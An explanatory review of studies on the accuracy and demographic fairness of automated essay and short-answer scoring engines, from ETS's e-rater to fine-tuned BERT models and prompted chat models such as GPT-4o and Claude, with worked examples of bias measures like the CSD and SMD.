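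distance = |h₁ − m₁| + |h₂ − m₂| + … + |h₁₀ − m₁₀|

Here h is the expert's decision about an idea (1 or 0) and m is the other marker's. The other markers were a second human expert, the fine-tuned Hebrew model and three prompted models. Each prompted model scored every idea three times, and m is its majority decision.

These are the average distances on the smoking question, with ten scored examples in each prompt.

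| Ideas in the answer | Second expert | Fine-tuned model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 2.43 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

All the engines agreed closely with the expert on complete answers and fairly closely on answers with none of the ideas. They did worse on answers with some of the ideas, especially the GPT models. On answers with six ideas, GPT-5.2 made nearly three of the ten decisions differently from the expert. The second human expert differed from the first on less than half a decision per answer. With only two examples per prompt, GPT-4o differed from the expert on 3.5 decisions per answer when the answers had five ideas.

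GPT-5.2 must have judged the same ideas less accurately when the answer was partly correct. Some ideas are probably harder to judge than others, but that alone can't explain its results. Suppose that, for each idea, GPT-5.2 had a fixed chance of crediting it when it was absent and a fixed chance of missing it when it was present. Answers with none of the ten ideas would then average the sum of the first chances (1.10 mistakes), and complete answers would average the sum of the second (0.09). Partly correct answers could average at most the total of the two, 1.19 mistakes, but they averaged 2.96.

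Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that fully right and fully wrong answers give clearer signals, while partly right answers require judgment about what the rubric demands. For example, a student who writes that smoking "does something to the oxygen in your blood" has used the right vocabulary but hasn't said that less oxygen reaches the muscles. A fine-tuned model can learn some of this judgment from hundreds of scored answers.

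A mark with a distance of three can be less than three points off, because opposite mistakes cancel out. If an engine credits one missing idea and overlooks one that is present, the distance is 2 but the total is correct. The direction of the error is certain only at the ends of the scale, where every mistake on an empty answer raises the mark and every mistake on a complete answer lowers it. In the middle, the published distances don't show whether students gained or lost marks. A group with many half-right answers would get less reliable marks from these engines, and its average might be too high, too low or about right.

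On the anemia question, the fine-tuned model and the GPT models produced a similar pattern, but Claude did not. Its average distance rose from 0.91 on the smoking question, the best of any prompted model, to 3.86, by far the worst. On average, it credited answers that contained none of the ten ideas with 5.57 of them. The prompts came from earlier work with GPT-4o, so better instructions might have prevented this. But a school that tested the prompted models only on the smoking question would have chosen Claude.

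On this question, the fine-tuned model missed an average of 1.18 ideas in complete answers, while the GPT models missed none. Although it was the most accurate model overall, it would have scored the best students about a point too low on average.

The test used only two similar questions with a shared rubric, and about 14 answers per question at each quality level, which is a narrow basis for general claims. The second expert had used the rubric before, so ordinary teachers might disagree with the first expert more often. People can also find some quality levels harder to mark. *Determinants of grader agreement* (Padó and Padó, 2021) compared six collections of short answers and found that correct answers were easier to grade. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since this test may do better, but GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o with the same number of examples, so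 a school would need to check.

### Wrong answers that pass as right

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues review several earlier studies that found chat models too generous to weak answers. In 2024, Chang and Ginter reported that GPT-4 failed too few answers from Finnish university courses and put too few in the bottom half of the scale. Kortemeyer had found similar leniency in introductory physics a year earlier. But in Grévisse's 2024 study of medical courses, models were harsher than people in some courses and more lenient in others.

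If an engine is lenient only toward wrong answers, the groups that give more of them gain most. On a question with only right and wrong answers, let p be the share of a group's answers that are right, f the engine's chance of accepting a wrong answer and m its chance of rejecting a right one. The group's average error is

(1 − p) × f − p × m

Suppose a scorer marks 15 percent of wrong answers as right (f = 0.15) and 5 percent of right answers as wrong (m = 0.05), regardless of who wrote them. A group that gets 40 percent of its answers right gains a net seven undeserved points per hundred answers, while a group that gets 70 percent right gains only one.

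A 2025 study in the International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education found over-scoring of this kind in German answers to PISA 2015, an international test of 15-year-olds. Students who mainly spoke a foreign language at home were marked too high because automated scoring less often marked wrong answers as wrong. The formula shows that this can happen even if an engine treats every wrong answer alike. It would be group-level bias if the engine accepted these students' wrong answers more often than other students' equally wrong ones. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by comparing f between groups, which is roughly what the CSD does on a right-or-wrong question.

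Over-scoring a weaker group on a test like PISA may not help that group. Countries use the test to find out which students their schools are serving poorly, and the extra marks make the gap between groups look smaller than it is.

Wrong answers may be harder to recognize because there are many ways to be wrong. Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and Alexandron called this the Anna Karenina principle in *Uncovering Measurement Biases in LLM Embedding Spaces* (2025), after the novel's opening line, which says that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is different. Describing the earlier study in the biology paper, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues explain that a language model's numerical representations of answers spread out as the answers become more incorrect, so answers that share a mistake are hard to group together.

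The 2025 study mainly concerned feedback. If software sorts a class's answers into clusters and a teacher writes an explanation for each cluster, students with good answers mostly end up in the right cluster, but students with poor ones may receive an explanation of a mistake they didn't make. Scattered wrong answers could also cause marking errors, because a model's training examples will include many answers close to any correct one but few close to a particular wrong one.

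This seems to conflict with the biology results, in which most engines easily recognized answers containing none of the required ideas. The scoring scale may explain the difference. A right-or-wrong question can count an answer with half the required ideas as wrong, and engines in the biology study scored such answers least accurately.

### When easy questions are hard for engines

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found that how well human raters agreed with each other on a question did not predict how well language models agreed with the raters. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for the models. The analysis covered 890 results from studies that used language models to score children's short answers to the same ten questions. Each result was the QWK between a model and human raters on one question.

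This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten questions. Its uncertainty interval runs from −0.27 to 0.28, so a moderate link in either direction is still possible. Even so, the result is a reason not to approve an engine for a question just because raters find the question easy.

The models agreed with raters less on reading questions than on science questions. Hardy attributes this to reading questions depending more on meaning and less on keywords. GPT-style models, which process text from left to right, also did worse on average than models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of each word. The evidence for this second gap is weaker, since it was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in four of the seven analyses. Hardy advises trusting the direction of both effects but not their size.

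Published results may also make the engines look better than they are. Hardy found that nearly every other paper on these ten questions either didn't report QWK or left out some of the questions, and accuses researchers of hiding poor results. The omissions could have more innocent causes, such as a preference for a different measure, but they leave less evidence about the questions where engines may do worst.

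Lower agreement on a question can also change the comparison between groups. If a regression-based engine's scores correlate with true scores at 0.85 on one question and 0.70 on another, it pulls scores 28 percent of the way toward the average on the first and 51 percent on the second. For a group whose answers average one point below the overall average, the engine will over-score by 0.28 points on the first question and 0.51 on the second. The same kind of engine could therefore shrink the gap between two groups more on a reading test than on a science test, even with the same students. Hardy's data can't confirm this, because a single QWK for each result doesn't show whether the errors fell on strong or weak answers.

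## Whether engines infer or use a student's identity

An essay can contain clues to its writer's group, such as dialect, a slip carried over from another language or a remark about a family event. A model might be able to identify the group from these clues without this affecting the mark. It might also mark differently if a teacher states the group outright, so the two possibilities need separate evidence.

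### Guessing a writer's group from an essay

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, examined how much a fine-tuned model picks up about a student's identity. Both worked for Cambium Assessment, the contractor for the Texas engine. They fine-tuned XLNet on about 12,400 PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. Its scores agreed with the human scores at a QWK of 0.864, compared with 0.745 between two human raters.

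They then tried to predict each writer's group in two ways. First, they trained separate XLNet models to predict the group from the essay. Second, they used the scoring model's hidden state, the list of numbers it produces from an essay just before calculating a score. They froze the part of the model that produces this list and trained a new final step to predict the group instead of the score.

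They measured success with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means the guesses are no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means they are all right. With two groups of equal size, a κ of 0.2 means about 60 percent of guesses are right. These ranges are across topics and exclude one topic with only seven test essays.

| What the model predicted | Separate models | Scoring model's hidden state |
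|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.28 |
| White | 0.12 to 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Black | 0.00 to 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| Economic disadvantage | 0.04 to 0.46 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| English learner | 0.00 to 0.77 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| Disability | 0.00 to 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.28 |

Most of these predictions are weak. The best gender prediction from the hidden state is equivalent to about 64 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The high figures for English learners come from one topic, distance learning. On every other topic, predictions from the hidden state reached 0.33 at most.

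### Why a recognizable group need not affect the mark

Kwako and Ormerod say they can't tell whether XLNet's marks use this information. A hidden state contains hundreds of numbers, and the final step can ignore some of them. Take a model with only two, q and d:

score = 3 + q

guess at the writer's group = d

Even if d identified every writer's group correctly, changing d would not affect the score. To test whether a real engine uses group identity, researchers could remove the part of the hidden state that predicts the group, then score the essays again. Kwako and Ormerod suggest this kind of removal as a possible remedy but didn't try it.

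A hidden state can also predict a student's group just by tracking writing quality. In PERSUADE, economically disadvantaged students score an average of 0.67 points lower than others. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, guessing economic status from an essay's score alone would give a κ of about 0.26. The hidden state did little better than that on any topic, so it may contain no information about economic status beyond essay quality.

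Gender is different because the hidden state probably does contain information about it beyond the score. Girls averaged only 0.23 points more than boys, which by the same calculation gives a κ of about 0.09, but the hidden state reached at least 0.19 on 12 of 14 topics. Word count, word length, number of sentences and a readability formula don't seem to explain this, since together they reached only 0.106.

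The marks themselves showed small gaps between groups. Kwako and Ormerod weighted the essays so that each group had the same mix of human scores, much as the CSD holds the human score fixed. With this weighting, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. Human raters had also given girls and White students higher average scores, so XLNet slightly magnified existing gaps. The estimates for economically disadvantaged students and English learners were larger, at −0.10 each, but weren't statistically significant.

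Random rater error could account for much of this. The apparent advantage that it gives the stronger group is roughly

(1 − reliability of the human score) × gap in average human scores

The gap between White and Black students was 0.30 points. If the scores' reliability equals the agreement between the two raters, 0.745, noise alone would produce apparent biases of 0.06 points for gender and 0.08 for race. These are nearly as large as the apparent biases Kwako and Ormerod found, if a standard deviation is about one point. However, two people rated each essay, so the final scores are probably more reliable than a single rater's, in which case noise might explain only about half of each apparent bias.

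XLNet's hidden state carries some information about gender, and its marks slightly favor girls, but the study does not show that the two are connected. Conversely, an engine that penalizes brevity will under-score a group of terse writers even if nobody could identify the group from the engine's hidden state.

### GPT-4o's guesses and its scoring errors

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, looked for a connection between GPT-4o's inferences about students' demographics and bias in its scoring. Using 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics, they prompted the model separately to infer the writer's gender, infer whether the writer was a native English speaker, and score the essay. GPT-4o could answer "uncertain" to either demographic question.

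The engine gave a definite answer on gender for only 4 to 13 percent of essays, depending on the topic, and about 92 percent of those answers were correct. It gave an answer on language background for nearly every essay, with an average accuracy of 82 percent.

That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because nine in ten of the writers were native speakers. On the summer projects topic, 849 of 875 were, so a program that always answered "native" would be right 97 percent of the time. GPT-4o was right 87 percent of the time, so it misclassified roughly 90 or more native speakers as non-native. It did better than always answering "native" on only one topic, distance learning (86 percent against 75), where a quarter of the writers were non-native. That larger share may also explain why Kwako and Ormerod's models identified English learners so well on that topic.

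Yang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's scoring errors on essays where it had identified the writer correctly with its errors on the rest. They found almost no gender bias in either set. For language, the CSD was 0.093 when GPT-4o had identified the writer correctly, so native or non-native status explained about 9 percent of the variation in error beyond what the human score did. The CSD wasn't statistically significant when GPT-4o had been wrong or unsure. The researchers conclude that scoring errors for non-native writers increase when the model correctly identifies them.

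This might suggest that GPT-4o recognizes non-native writers and marks them accordingly, but the regression results can also be grouped by what GPT-4o guessed the writer to be. The figures are average errors in points, with the few "uncertain" answers counted as wrong guesses.

| Actual writer | GPT-4o guessed native | GPT-4o guessed non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.37 | 0.71 |

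Errors were larger when GPT-4o guessed that an essay's writer was non-native, even if the writer was a native speaker. A simpler explanation is that the awkward sentences that prompt this guess may also make the scores less accurate. GPT-4o scored the essays in a separate session, without access to its earlier guesses, and could have made these errors without inferring anything about the writer. The gap between 0.46 and 0.71 might still reflect something about the writer's background, or non-native writers' essays may have contained more awkward sentences.

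It also isn't clear whether a positive error means a mark that was too high or too low. Yang and colleagues discuss the errors as if they were absolute values, but some topics have negative averages, which absolute values can't produce. The pattern was clear on three topics but reversed on a fourth, and one topic, distance learning, supplied two-thirds of the non-native writers.

### Adding the group to the training data

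An experimenter can avoid these difficulties by giving the engine the writer's group and checking whether the mark changes. Ch'ng and Chua did this during training, using two versions of their DistilBERT engine. One received the prompt and the essay. The other also received labels for the student's economic status, disability, English-learner status, gender and race, placed before each piece of the essay.

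The labels lowered the engine's agreement with human markers (QWK) from 0.727 to 0.656. They also raised the number of group comparisons with a statistically significant difference in error from 4 to 7 out of 19. Average marks rose for everyone, and most for several disadvantaged groups.

| Group | Human score | Engine, essay only | Engine, essay and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 2.36 | 2.56 | 2.76 |
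| No disability | 3.03 | 3.13 | 3.26 |
| English learner | 2.51 | 2.65 | 2.82 |
| Not an English learner | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 2.77 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Not economically disadvantaged | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.39 |

Economically disadvantaged students gained 0.17 points from the labels, and other students gained 0.11. Ch'ng and Chua describe this extra rise as a systematic upward bias toward historically marginalized groups, but it was small, at 0.06 points.

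The result is also odd if the engine was using the labels as information. Human scores are lower on average for disadvantaged students, so an engine trained to predict those scores should learn to predict lower ones when given the label. Loukina and colleagues' speech engine moved in that direction when each native language had its own formula, and its CSD more than doubled.

The more likely cause is that engines tend to pull scores toward the middle, and less accurate engines do this more. The gains from the labels broadly fit this explanation. They were largest (0.20) for students with disabilities, who had the lowest human scores, and among the smallest (0.11 to 0.13) for the groups with the highest human scores. The study shows that adding labels to an engine's input can make its scoring less accurate, but it is much weaker evidence that the engine learned to favor any group.

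### Telling a chat model who the writer is

A teacher can tell a prompted model a student's identity in a few words. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a study presented in March 2026, tested how this affects scores, using writing by 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16. They had answered three open-ended questions for a mental health trial, and the researchers joined each person's answers into one text. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored every text out of 100 in four ways: alone, with demographic details, with a rubric, and with both.

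In the regression, demographic details raised scores by an average of 2.22 points and the rubric lowered them by 3.04. With both, scores were close to those for the text alone. The researchers say that the two effects offset each other, which is true of the average, but a teacher could wrongly conclude that a rubric makes the models less sensitive to who the writer is. The rubric made marking stricter, but when the models had it, adding demographic details still raised scores by about 2.7 or 3.5 points, depending on how one reads the reported coefficient for the combination. The two models' scores also correlated much less with each other when the models had both (0.38) than when they had the rubric alone (0.76).

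*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* suggests that newer models may inflate marks for marginalized students to appear fair. The results by group only partly support this. Scores rose by 2.16 points for transgender and gender-diverse students and by 1.65 for lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer students, but also by 1.73 for White students. Scores for Black and Asian students did not change by a statistically significant amount, though a real change is harder to detect in smaller groups. Since 79 percent of the sample belonged to a sexual minority, many of the White students did too. The models may have given higher marks to any writer they had personal information about.

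The original trial hadn't recorded students' economic status or religion, so the researchers simulated both. Simulated labels can show how a model reacts to being told that a student is poor, but not how it marks writing by students who are poor. The researchers also added several details at once and never showed the same text with a different race, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one label. Human raters scored only 5 percent of the texts, to check the rubric, so the study also can't show whether the higher or lower marks were closer to what the writing deserved.

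A companion study, *Feedback or Filtering?*, also gave the same 652 texts to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose marks rose the most, by about one standard deviation (effect size 1.01). When identity details were included, the models' explanations dealt more with grammar and structure and less with emotional insight. One student, whom the researchers call Mara, wrote concisely, and her mark didn't rise when the models were given her identity. DeepSeek's feedback recommended more elaboration. No one tested whether a longer version would have scored higher, so this case is only anecdotal evidence about concise writers.

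Engines may have been giving higher marks for any stated identity for some time. Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, describes an experiment by Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac in which ChatGPT gave higher scores when told a student's race than when told nothing, with no significant difference between Black and White students. Score gaps appeared when the description only hinted at race, for example through the type of school.

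### Changing only the label

The clearest test changes the student's apparent identity and keeps the essay otherwise the same. Hardy gives an example in which ChatGPT scored a third grader's essay higher when the prompt described the student as White rather than Black. This is only one essay, and chat models often score the same essay differently on a second try. In *Did the Names I Used within My Essay Affect My Score?*, Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and colleagues (2024) swapped personal names inside essays. According to Ch'ng and Chua, this had no apparent effect on the scores.

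Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested recent models much more thoroughly. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, under filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen". Each model rated each version 152 times. On average, Claude and Gemini rated the "Chen" versions 0.05 points lower than the "Sergey" versions, while GPT rated them no differently.

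Some single documents showed larger effects than the averages. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for a sample answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 points less for part of a popular book. A standard audit would average these differences and find little bias, even though the name affected both marks. The experiment used only one name of each kind, so it can't show whether the models were reacting to ethnicity or just to those particular words. In a small check, Popov also found that a label's effect changed when he uploaded the file instead of pasting the text, so the effect sizes may be different in a classroom tool.

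Sometimes the student's work itself contains clues to their identity. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, presented in April 2026, tested eight older models on two sets of mathematics answers that both deserved 67 percent. One set mentioned an expensive grocery store, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned a discount store, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the second set 10 points lower and GPT-4 Turbo about 2 points lower. Five models scored both sets the same, but this is weak evidence that they were unbiased, because several gave full marks despite the errors, which could have hidden a preference. The answers in the published example also differ numerically, with $23.03 for the richer student and $23.0 for the poorer one. If that isn't a misprint, a strict marker could have had another reason to deduct points.

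An engine's written comments can also change with a student's stated identity. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) found this for gender, and *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports it for several other characteristics. A change in the comments doesn't imply that the mark changes too.

### Favoring a group and being blind to it

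An engine that adds two points because a student is transgender or poor shows group-level bias just as much as one that takes two points off, and the extra points may hide a need for help. The 652-student study recommends keeping identity out of scoring, as does a later summary by the same authors, *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*.

Telling a chat model that a student is still learning English could in principle remove an unfair penalty on a test of reasoning. A teacher who knows this about a student may look past missing articles and see a good argument, but Kucia and colleagues suspect that a model that hasn't been told applies a native speaker's standard. Still, the rise in marks in the 652-student study doesn't look like a correction of this kind, since White students gained about as much as most of the other groups whose marks rose, and nobody showed that the original marks were too low.

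Withholding students' identities from an engine guarantees only that identical essays get identical marks, apart from the model's random variation. Equally skilled students may write differently, and an engine that deducts points for African American English can under-score the students who use it without any information about their race. Kwako and Ormerod's XLNet received no identity labels when it scored essays, and neither did GPT-4o in a 2024 ETS experiment described by The Hechinger Report. In that experiment, Asian American students lost about a quarter of a point more than other students did, relative to the scores human raters gave.

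## Differences by gender, race and economic status

Most audits of scoring engines find small differences by gender, race and economic status. On a six-point scale, a typical engine changes the gap between two groups' average scores by about a tenth of a point or less compared with human raters. The clearest exceptions involve Asian students. Older engines tended to score them higher than human raters did, and GPT-4o scored them lower.

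### e-rater on the GRE

At the time of the main e-rater studies, the GRE included two essays. Test-takers took a position on a general claim in the "issue" essay and assessed someone else's reasoning in the "argument" essay. In 2007, ETS began using e-rater, its feature-based engine, to score both.

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) checked e-rater against human raters on about 3,000 issue essays and about 3,000 argument essays. On issue essays, e-rater's marks correlated with a rater's marks more closely than two raters' marks did with each other, for both genders and every ethnic group. Average marks were also close, according to a summary of the study in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies. But on argument essays, African American men and women averaged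 about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from people. The largest gap was for test-takers in mainland China, whose issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from people.

In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) looked for the causes of such gaps. An earlier version of their study, also in the ETS collection, used essays from 2009 and 2010 and reports these averages for the issue task.

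| Group | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |
| Test-takers in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |

Of these groups, only test-takers in mainland China fell outside the usual limit of 0.10. Differences by gender raised no concern. On argument essays, e-rater over-scored test-takers in mainland China and under-scored African Americans and test-takers in Taiwan, each by more than ETS considered acceptable.

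Raters gave African American and Asian test-takers almost the same average score, but e-rater scored the first group 0.07 points lower than the raters did and the second 0.09 points higher. This is more likely to come from some feature of the writing that e-rater and the raters weigh differently than from an error that depends only on essay quality, since the raters judged the two groups' essays about equally good. A tendency to score toward the middle can't explain it either, because e-rater's scores were more spread out than the raters' in both groups. An auditor who checked each group separately against the limit of 0.10 would pass both and miss the 0.16-point difference between them.

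### What e-rater rewarded

Bridgeman and colleagues doubted that language explained the high marks in mainland China, because e-rater did not over-score test-takers in Taiwan, who mostly share the same first language. They suspected coaching instead. Schools in mainland China that prepare students for the test encourage them to memorize long passages of general, grammatically correct English. Human raters mark down text that doesn't address the question, but e-rater had trouble detecting such text. The smaller over-scoring on argument essays, where memorized passages are harder to fit in, supports this explanation. ETS developed software to find passages that closely match those in other test-takers' essays.

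The feature scores suggest another cause. Test-takers in mainland China wrote longer issue essays than other test-takers and got more credit from e-rater for organization and vocabulary, but they also made more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Five expert raters then re-marked 403 essays on which e-rater and the original rater had disagreed most, written by test-takers in mainland China and Taiwan and by African American test-takers. The researchers concluded that e-rater penalizes language errors too lightly, gives length too much weight and occasionally gives content too little.

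Ramineni and Williamson trace part of the disagreement to how the two kinds of marker combine what they notice. Raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. Suppose an engine uses this formula:

score = 1 + 0.3 × sections + 0.004 × words − 0.1 × errors per hundred words

An essay with six sections, 450 words and eight errors per hundred words gets 1 + 1.8 + 1.8 − 0.8 = 3.8. A rater might cap the score at 3 if the errors often obscure the meaning. The formula has no such cap, so length and structure make up for the errors. Another essay, with three sections, 250 words and one error per hundred words, exposes the central flaw in the argument. The formula gives it 2.8. A rater who thinks that finding the flaw deserves at least a 4 would score it more than a point higher.

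This account fits the over-scoring in mainland China better than the under-scoring of African American test-takers. Leniency about errors would raise a group's marks. Overvaluing length would lower a group's marks if its essays were shorter than others with the same human score, and undervaluing content would lower them if its arguments were unusually good for the essays' length and polish. Either condition could hold for the African American argument essays. If length is the cause, a penalty on concise writers would explain part of the racial gap.

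ETS used these e-rater scores only to decide when a GRE essay needed another human reader, and Ramineni and Williamson report that this prevented harm to test-takers' scores.

### Trained engines

Studies show that an engine trained on human scores can be fair by one characteristic and unfair by another. *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three engines on essays by upper elementary school students, scored for how well they used evidence from a text. One engine used features designed by people, one was a neural network, and one combined the two. The researchers applied three definitions of fairness and found that different engines had different biases by gender, race and socioeconomic status. All the essays answered the same question, so the pattern might not hold for other tasks.

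Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, testing nine engines on 20,626 PERSUADE 2.0 essays on 12 questions. Five engines were trained on essays on the same question they later scored. The other four were trained only on essays on other questions, as a school would need to score a new question without paying raters first.

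The researchers calculated the three regression measures of bias for each engine and question: overall score accuracy, overall score difference and the CSD. The last three columns of this table show how many of the 12 questions had a statistically significant difference by economic status.

| Engine | Trained on | QWK | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
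| BERT (3 layers) | Same question | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| CNN-LSTM-ATT | Same question | 0.789 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R²BERT | Same question | 0.777 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM | Same question | 0.739 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| SVM, all features | Same question | 0.733 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SVM, general features | Other questions | 0.744 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PAES | Other questions | 0.680 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| RankSVM | Other questions | 0.579 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
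| TDNN | Other questions | 0.450 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The SVMs (support vector machines) are conventional statistical models that use hand-designed features. The other models, apart from RankSVM, are neural networks. The counts come from the paper's results for each question, which for TDNN differ slightly from the paper's summary.

Yang and colleagues conclude that engines trained on the question they score are often more biased by economic status, but much of this depends on one engine, SKIPFLOW-LSTM. Without it, the same-question engines average fewer questions with a significant difference than the other engines do on overall score accuracy (0 compared with 0.5) and overall score difference (0.5 compared with 2.5). They average more only on the CSD (2.5 compared with 1).

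SKIPFLOW's results are also hard to believe. On one question, its marks were off by an average of 0.53 points across all students, but the averages for richer and poorer students differed by 0.51. For both figures to be right, one group's average error must have been only about 0.2 or 0.3 points and the other's more than 0.7. No engine in the study had an overall average error close to the lower figure. The researchers may have evaluated this engine incorrectly.

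The rest of the table mostly fits the mathematical predictions for these measures. Inaccurate engines over-score weaker groups because they pull marks toward the middle. The two least accurate engines have the most significant overall score differences apart from SKIPFLOW. An accurate engine avoids this problem but can still show a CSD because of rater noise. The engines with the highest agreement show only CSDs.

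The CSD can be converted into points. BERT's largest value for economic status was 0.026, which, given the size of its errors, means a difference of about 0.2 points between richer and poorer students with the same human score. In PERSUADE as a whole, richer students' human average was 0.67 points higher. If the reliability of the human scores is between 0.745 and 0.85, rater noise alone would produce an apparent advantage for richer students of

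(1 − 0.745) × 0.67 = 0.17 points, or (1 − 0.85) × 0.67 = 0.10 points

Noise could account for much of the difference even on BERT's worst question. The CSD measures only the size of the difference, and the study doesn't report which group gained.

Economic status still stands out. With nine engines and 12 questions, there were 108 comparisons for each characteristic. The CSD was significant in 16 of them for economic status, six for disability, five for gender and two for race (White students compared with all others). If the researchers used the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about five significant results for each characteristic.

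The gender results don't look like chance, however, because four of the five came from the same engine, the SVM with general features. That engine had no significant CSD for economic status, disability or race. A school that chose it because it scored poorer students fairly could introduce a small difference in how boys and girls are scored (its largest CSD for gender was 0.013). As Litman and colleagues found, a lack of bias on one characteristic is little evidence about the others.

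For disability, BERT had a significant CSD on two of the 12 questions (0.013 and 0.017). The average size of its errors differed by only 0.004 points between students with and without disabilities, but this figure averages over all 12 questions, some of which favored one group and some the other. The figure also doesn't show whether marks were too high or too low.

When Ch'ng and Chua's DistilBERT engine scored from the essay alone, it was 0.10 points more generous to students with disabilities than to other students, which would be expected if it pulled scores toward the middle. It was about equally generous to richer and poorer students.

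### Who is in the training essays

Group differences may arise because an engine was trained on too few essays by some kinds of student. Schaller and colleagues tested this in 2024 with essays by German secondary students. They trained conventional models, neural networks and language models on balanced samples and on samples skewed toward students with high or low cognitive ability. According to a summary of the study in Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper on GPT-4o, the skewed training produced no bias but made the engines much less accurate for students unlike those in the training sample.

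Those two findings are compatible because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a measure of bias, even though each affected student still gets the wrong mark.

The result also complicates the common remedy of adding more essays from an under-represented group. Doing so may make that group's marks more accurate, but it won't necessarily remove a consistent gap, which can come from the features an engine relies on or the human scores it learns from. Under-representation by race or income also differs from under-representation by ability. A sample with no strong writers contains few high-scoring essays, but a sample with few low-income students may still include essays at every level.

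### GPT-4o with examples

Two audits of GPT-4o used similar American essays but different prompts. In one, Burleigh and colleagues used about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0 that had never been public, so the model could not have learned their scores in training. Their prompt included a sample essay for each mark and the share of essays that had received that mark.

The researchers judged bias to be minimal, but their standard was lenient. They treated a difference as important only if it reached half a standard deviation, five times the usual limit for the SMD. The difference between GPT-4o's average scores and the raters' was statistically significant for every group except Asian and Pacific Islander students and American Indian and Alaskan Native students. The researchers describe all the differences as small or negligible, but that description could cover a difference of 0.2 standard deviations,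 which is twice the usual limit.

Most of their other figures describe gaps between groups of students in GPT-4o's own marks. Asian and Pacific Islander students scored 0.71 standard deviations higher than Black students, students who were not economically disadvantaged scored 0.38 higher than those who were, and the gap between girls and boys was 0.08. Raters' marks showed similar patterns, so these gaps aren't evidence that GPT-4o added bias.

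They aren't good evidence of its absence either, because dividing by the standard deviation hides compression. If two groups differ by 0.7 points in the raters' marks, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and by 0.5 points in GPT-4o's marks, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the standardized gap is about 0.7 in both cases, even though GPT-4o's gap is 0.2 points smaller. GPT-4o's marks varied less than the raters' within every group, so this kind of compression probably happened.

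The difference for Asian students was not significant, possibly because GPT-4o scored most groups slightly higher than human raters did, but not Asian students. GPT-4o's overall average was 3.10, while raters' average on the public ASAP 2.0 essays is about 3, though the unpublished essays may differ. Asian students had slightly higher human scores than Black students, so this pattern would be a mild form of what ETS found.

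### GPT-4o without examples

In the ETS experiment, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang gave GPT-4o the scoring guide that raters had used but no scored essays. The Hechinger Report described results from their unpublished June 2024 draft. On 13,121 PERSUADE essays, GPT-4o's average score was 2.8 and the raters' was 3.7. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from raters, a gap of about 1.1 points. The gap was about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students alike.

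GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6, while the human raters gave 732 essays that score. It gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that the raters had scored 5. The raters scored Asian American students highest, so The Hechinger Report asked whether GPT-4o's scarcity of top marks explained why it lowered their scores more than other students' scores.

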